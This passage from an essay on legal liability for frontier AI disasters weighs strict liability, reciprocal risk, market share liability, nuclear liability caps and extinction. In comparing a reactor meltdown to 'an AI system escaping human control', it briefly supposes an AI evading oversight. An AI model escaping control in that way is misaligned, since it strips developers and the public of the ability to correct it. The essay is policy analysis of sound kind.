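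Porcaro argues that American courts already have a suitable rule for such accidents. They apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. He thinks advanced AI qualifies because developers cannot make its safeguards perfect. Under this rule, the company hosting the model and the person using it could each be liable for the victim's full loss. He admits that courts have traditionally used the rule for injuries and property damage, not for stolen data or financial losses, but state legislatures could extend it to those.

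His case rests on the danger that remains after reasonable care, regardless of whether the victims also endanger the developer. His test and Fletcher's often lead to the same result, but they differ when two mining companies blast beside each other's tunnels. The blasting is ultrahazardous, so it passes his test, but it fails Fletcher's because the risk between the companies is reciprocal.

Deliberate misuse complicates both tests because a third person does the harm. Ramakrishnan describes a beginner who learns to program from a model and later uses that skill to steal from someone's cryptocurrency account. The thief imposed the one-way risk, and the developer did little more than a good textbook might have. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. But a model that could design a new disease unaided would contribute far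 more to the danger. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate, and they think AI developers should be too.

It is difficult to decide which AI risks are nonreciprocal. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with others that can only find flaws in complicated or simple code. He sees decreasing danger across these abilities but no sharp difference between them. Fletcher's definition requires a risk that is different in kind as well as greater in degree, which may be hard to identify on such a scale. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) similarly objects to strict liability for all AI because a treadmill with AI in it is less dangerous than AI used for demolition. A court or legislature could reasonably find a nonreciprocal risk in a particular use of a frontier model, but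 not in AI as a whole.

### Do people who use AI share in the risk?

In Fletcher's account, drivers must accept one another's ordinary risks because each contributes as much danger as he faces. Many of the people whom an AI disaster might harm use AI themselves, and a developer could argue that they too have joined a shared activity and must accept its ordinary risks. But unlike a driver, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe contributes almost no danger.

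The objection is stronger if paying for AI counts as contributing to the risk. If everyone used AI equally, and a disaster threatened everyone equally, each person would have helped finance as much danger as they faced. But AI use is far from equal. The owner of a company that runs thousands of AI agents could catch the same engineered disease as a child who has never used a computer. Users also have no say in which models a developer trains or how carefully it tests them. Their use of AI may be a reason to ask them to share some of the cost of accidents, but it does not make them a danger to the developer.

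A separate problem is that American law generally reserves strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models "are clearly not activities of common usage", because they need so much computing power. Courts might disagree. Shavell explains that an activity can count as common even if only one company does it, provided it is "pervasive within the community". A gas company's pipes are an example, and frontier AI, which only a few companies develop, could be another.

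A court that refused strict liability because an activity is common would not have found that the risk is reciprocal. Gas pipes are common, but households do not endanger the gas company as it endangers them. An activity is just as dangerous to the people near it when others do the same thing elsewhere. Shavell found no other country that restricts strict liability in this way, and he would abolish the restriction.

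AI could still become a more reciprocal risk. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, and cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that openly available Chinese models would match his company's newest model at hacking within 18 months. If ordinary businesses all ran agents that could break into one another's systems, they would resemble Fletcher's mill owners, each with a reservoir that might flood a neighbour. A household without such an agent would still face a nonreciprocal risk. Nuclear risk is unlikely to become more reciprocal, because few people who live near a reactor will ever operate one.

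### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they examine. They compare a reactor meltdown to an AI system escaping human control, but accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

People near a damaged reactor may struggle to prove that it caused their cancers, but they know which reactor released the radiation. The source of an AI disaster might be less obvious. The blogger aashishreddy gives the example of a model whose answers contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. If the attackers used two companies' models and a public textbook, victims might not be able to show which one the attack depended on. Fletcher's test compares a victim with a particular defendant, so it is of little use until someone has identified the defendant.

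*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers whether existing legal doctrines can handle such problems. One is market share liability, which courts have used when victims could not tell whose product had harmed them. If three developers had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, they would pay $500 million, $300 million and $200 million of a $1 billion loss. The doctrine works best when the products are nearly identical. AI models differ in what they can do and how well their developers protect them, so a careful company might pay for a careless rival's mistake.

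There is also no record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to estimate their frequency. aashishreddy contrasts this with nuclear insurance, where designs changed slowly and earlier incidents helped insurers judge the risk. Insurers also had almost no accidents to study when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, but a reactor built in the 1960s could run for decades while experience of it accumulated. A developer may replace an AI model within a year, and the old model's record may be of little use in judging the new one. Any AI cap that legislators chose would be at least as arbitrary as the $500 million of federal cover that Congress chose in 1957.

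The victims of an AI disaster may also live anywhere, a problem that Tran studies using nuclear liability as one model. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a disaster did the same damage to people everywhere, about 96% of the victims would live outside the country. A cap passed by Congress would limit what they could recover in American courts, although, unlike Duke Power's neighbours, they could not vote for members of Congress. Foreign courts could ignore the cap, since no AI treaty sends all claims to a single country as the nuclear treaties do. An American cap might therefore protect a developer less than it expected and still reduce what many victims received.

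### Harm that no fund can compensate

Some people in the field fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Porcaro leaves that possibility aside, and Trout's plan covers only insurable catastrophes. Extinction would also kill the developer's staff and shareholders, so they have a strong reason to avoid it if they believe it is possible. But sharing the danger does not make the risk reciprocal, just as a pilot's death when his aircraft hits a house does not mean the family inside had endangered him.

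Money already fails to make good a single death. Shavell shows this with a simple model in which u(y) is a person's well-being with wealth y, and an injury reduces it by d. A payment of c would restore the person's original position if

u(y + c) − d = u(y)

More money always helps in this model, but well-being can never rise above some maximum, u*. If d is greater than u* − u(y), no payment is large enough to make up for the injury. Suppose the maximum is 100, the person starts at 80 and the injury takes away 50. Even unlimited wealth would then bring the person to no more than 50, which is still below 80.

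A court can at least compensate the victim's family after an ordinary fatal accident. Extinction would leave no family, court or company, so the developer would pay nothing with or without a cap. The Supreme Court upheld the nuclear cap partly because victims received a guaranteed fund in exchange for their right to sue, but that exchange is impossible for extinction because nobody would be left to receive the money.

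A cap could still matter before the disaster if it limited the punitive damages for near misses that Weil has proposed. Suppose a developer's methods carry a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and a court values each life at only $1 million. The average loss is $8 billion a year. If the same methods lead to a near miss one year in ten, the damages for each near miss would need to be about $80 billion to cover that loss. A $20 billion cap that included punitive damages would remove three-quarters of that sum. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction with confidence, so the right amount would be a guess, but a low cap would prevent courts from awarding even a rough estimate.

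Fletcher accepted that society could allow a one-way risk if it compensated the people harmed. A developer that risks extinction cannot meet that condition, however much it pays. Its supporters would need another reason to let it continue, such as strong evidence beforehand that the chance of extinction is small enough, or the agreement of the people who would bear the risk. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability after the event is inadequate for frontier AI, and calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the dangers before harm occurs.
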